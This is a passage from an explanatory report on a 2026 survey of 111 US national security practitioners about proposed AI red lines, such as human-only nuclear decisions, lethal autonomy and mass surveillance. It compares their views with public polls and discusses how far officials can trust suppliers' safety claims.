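Officials who deal with AI at work had their own reasons to distrust the companies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years' experience there. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the work.

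The researchers listed possible red lines and asked respondents which ones they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. A majority supported both limits Anthropic had demanded, but by much smaller margins than they supported limits on nuclear weapons.

| Proposed red line | Share of practitioners in favour |
|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
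| No military action by AI on its own that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI mass surveillance | 52% |

The practitioners supported a limit on surveillance about as much as the public did in ITIF's February poll (52% against 54%), but were much less supportive of a limit on weapons (56% against 79%), although the questions were different. Some may have wanted to keep autonomous weapons available for defence against drone swarms or fast missiles, where waiting for a human could be fatal. As a group, the practitioners still ranked fully autonomous lethal systems second among the military risks of AI. The surveillance limit came last among the red lines listed, but the question's mention of escalation may have lowered its support, since domestic surveillance rarely leads to war.

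With only 111 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ±9 points, so neither 56% nor 52% is clearly a majority. The sample was not random, and 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they may have been more alert to AI's dangers than the average officer.

The practitioners were less eager than the public to slow AI down. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) notes that the practitioners' survey closed just before the Hugging Face break-in became known, so their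 views may since have become more cautious.

The practitioners' written answers were more critical of companies than their votes on red lines were. Several complained that the government lacked its own technical experts and had to rely on vendors' claims, which gave companies a chance to shape policy for profit. An official with that worry could easily see a supplier's refusal as another way to steer the government. Others wrote that current models were too unreliable for national security work without close human checking, which was also Anthropic's argument about weapons.

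Respondents also said the government had little independent capacity to test AI systems. That weakens the Pentagon's claim that it can judge for itself when a model is ready for use in a weapon, but it also leaves officials unable to check whether a company's safety reasons for refusing are true. Asked which measures would best reduce catastrophic risks from AI, the practitioners rated testing and evaluation highest. Reliable test results would help officials challenge a supplier's unjustified refusals and make justified ones harder to ignore.
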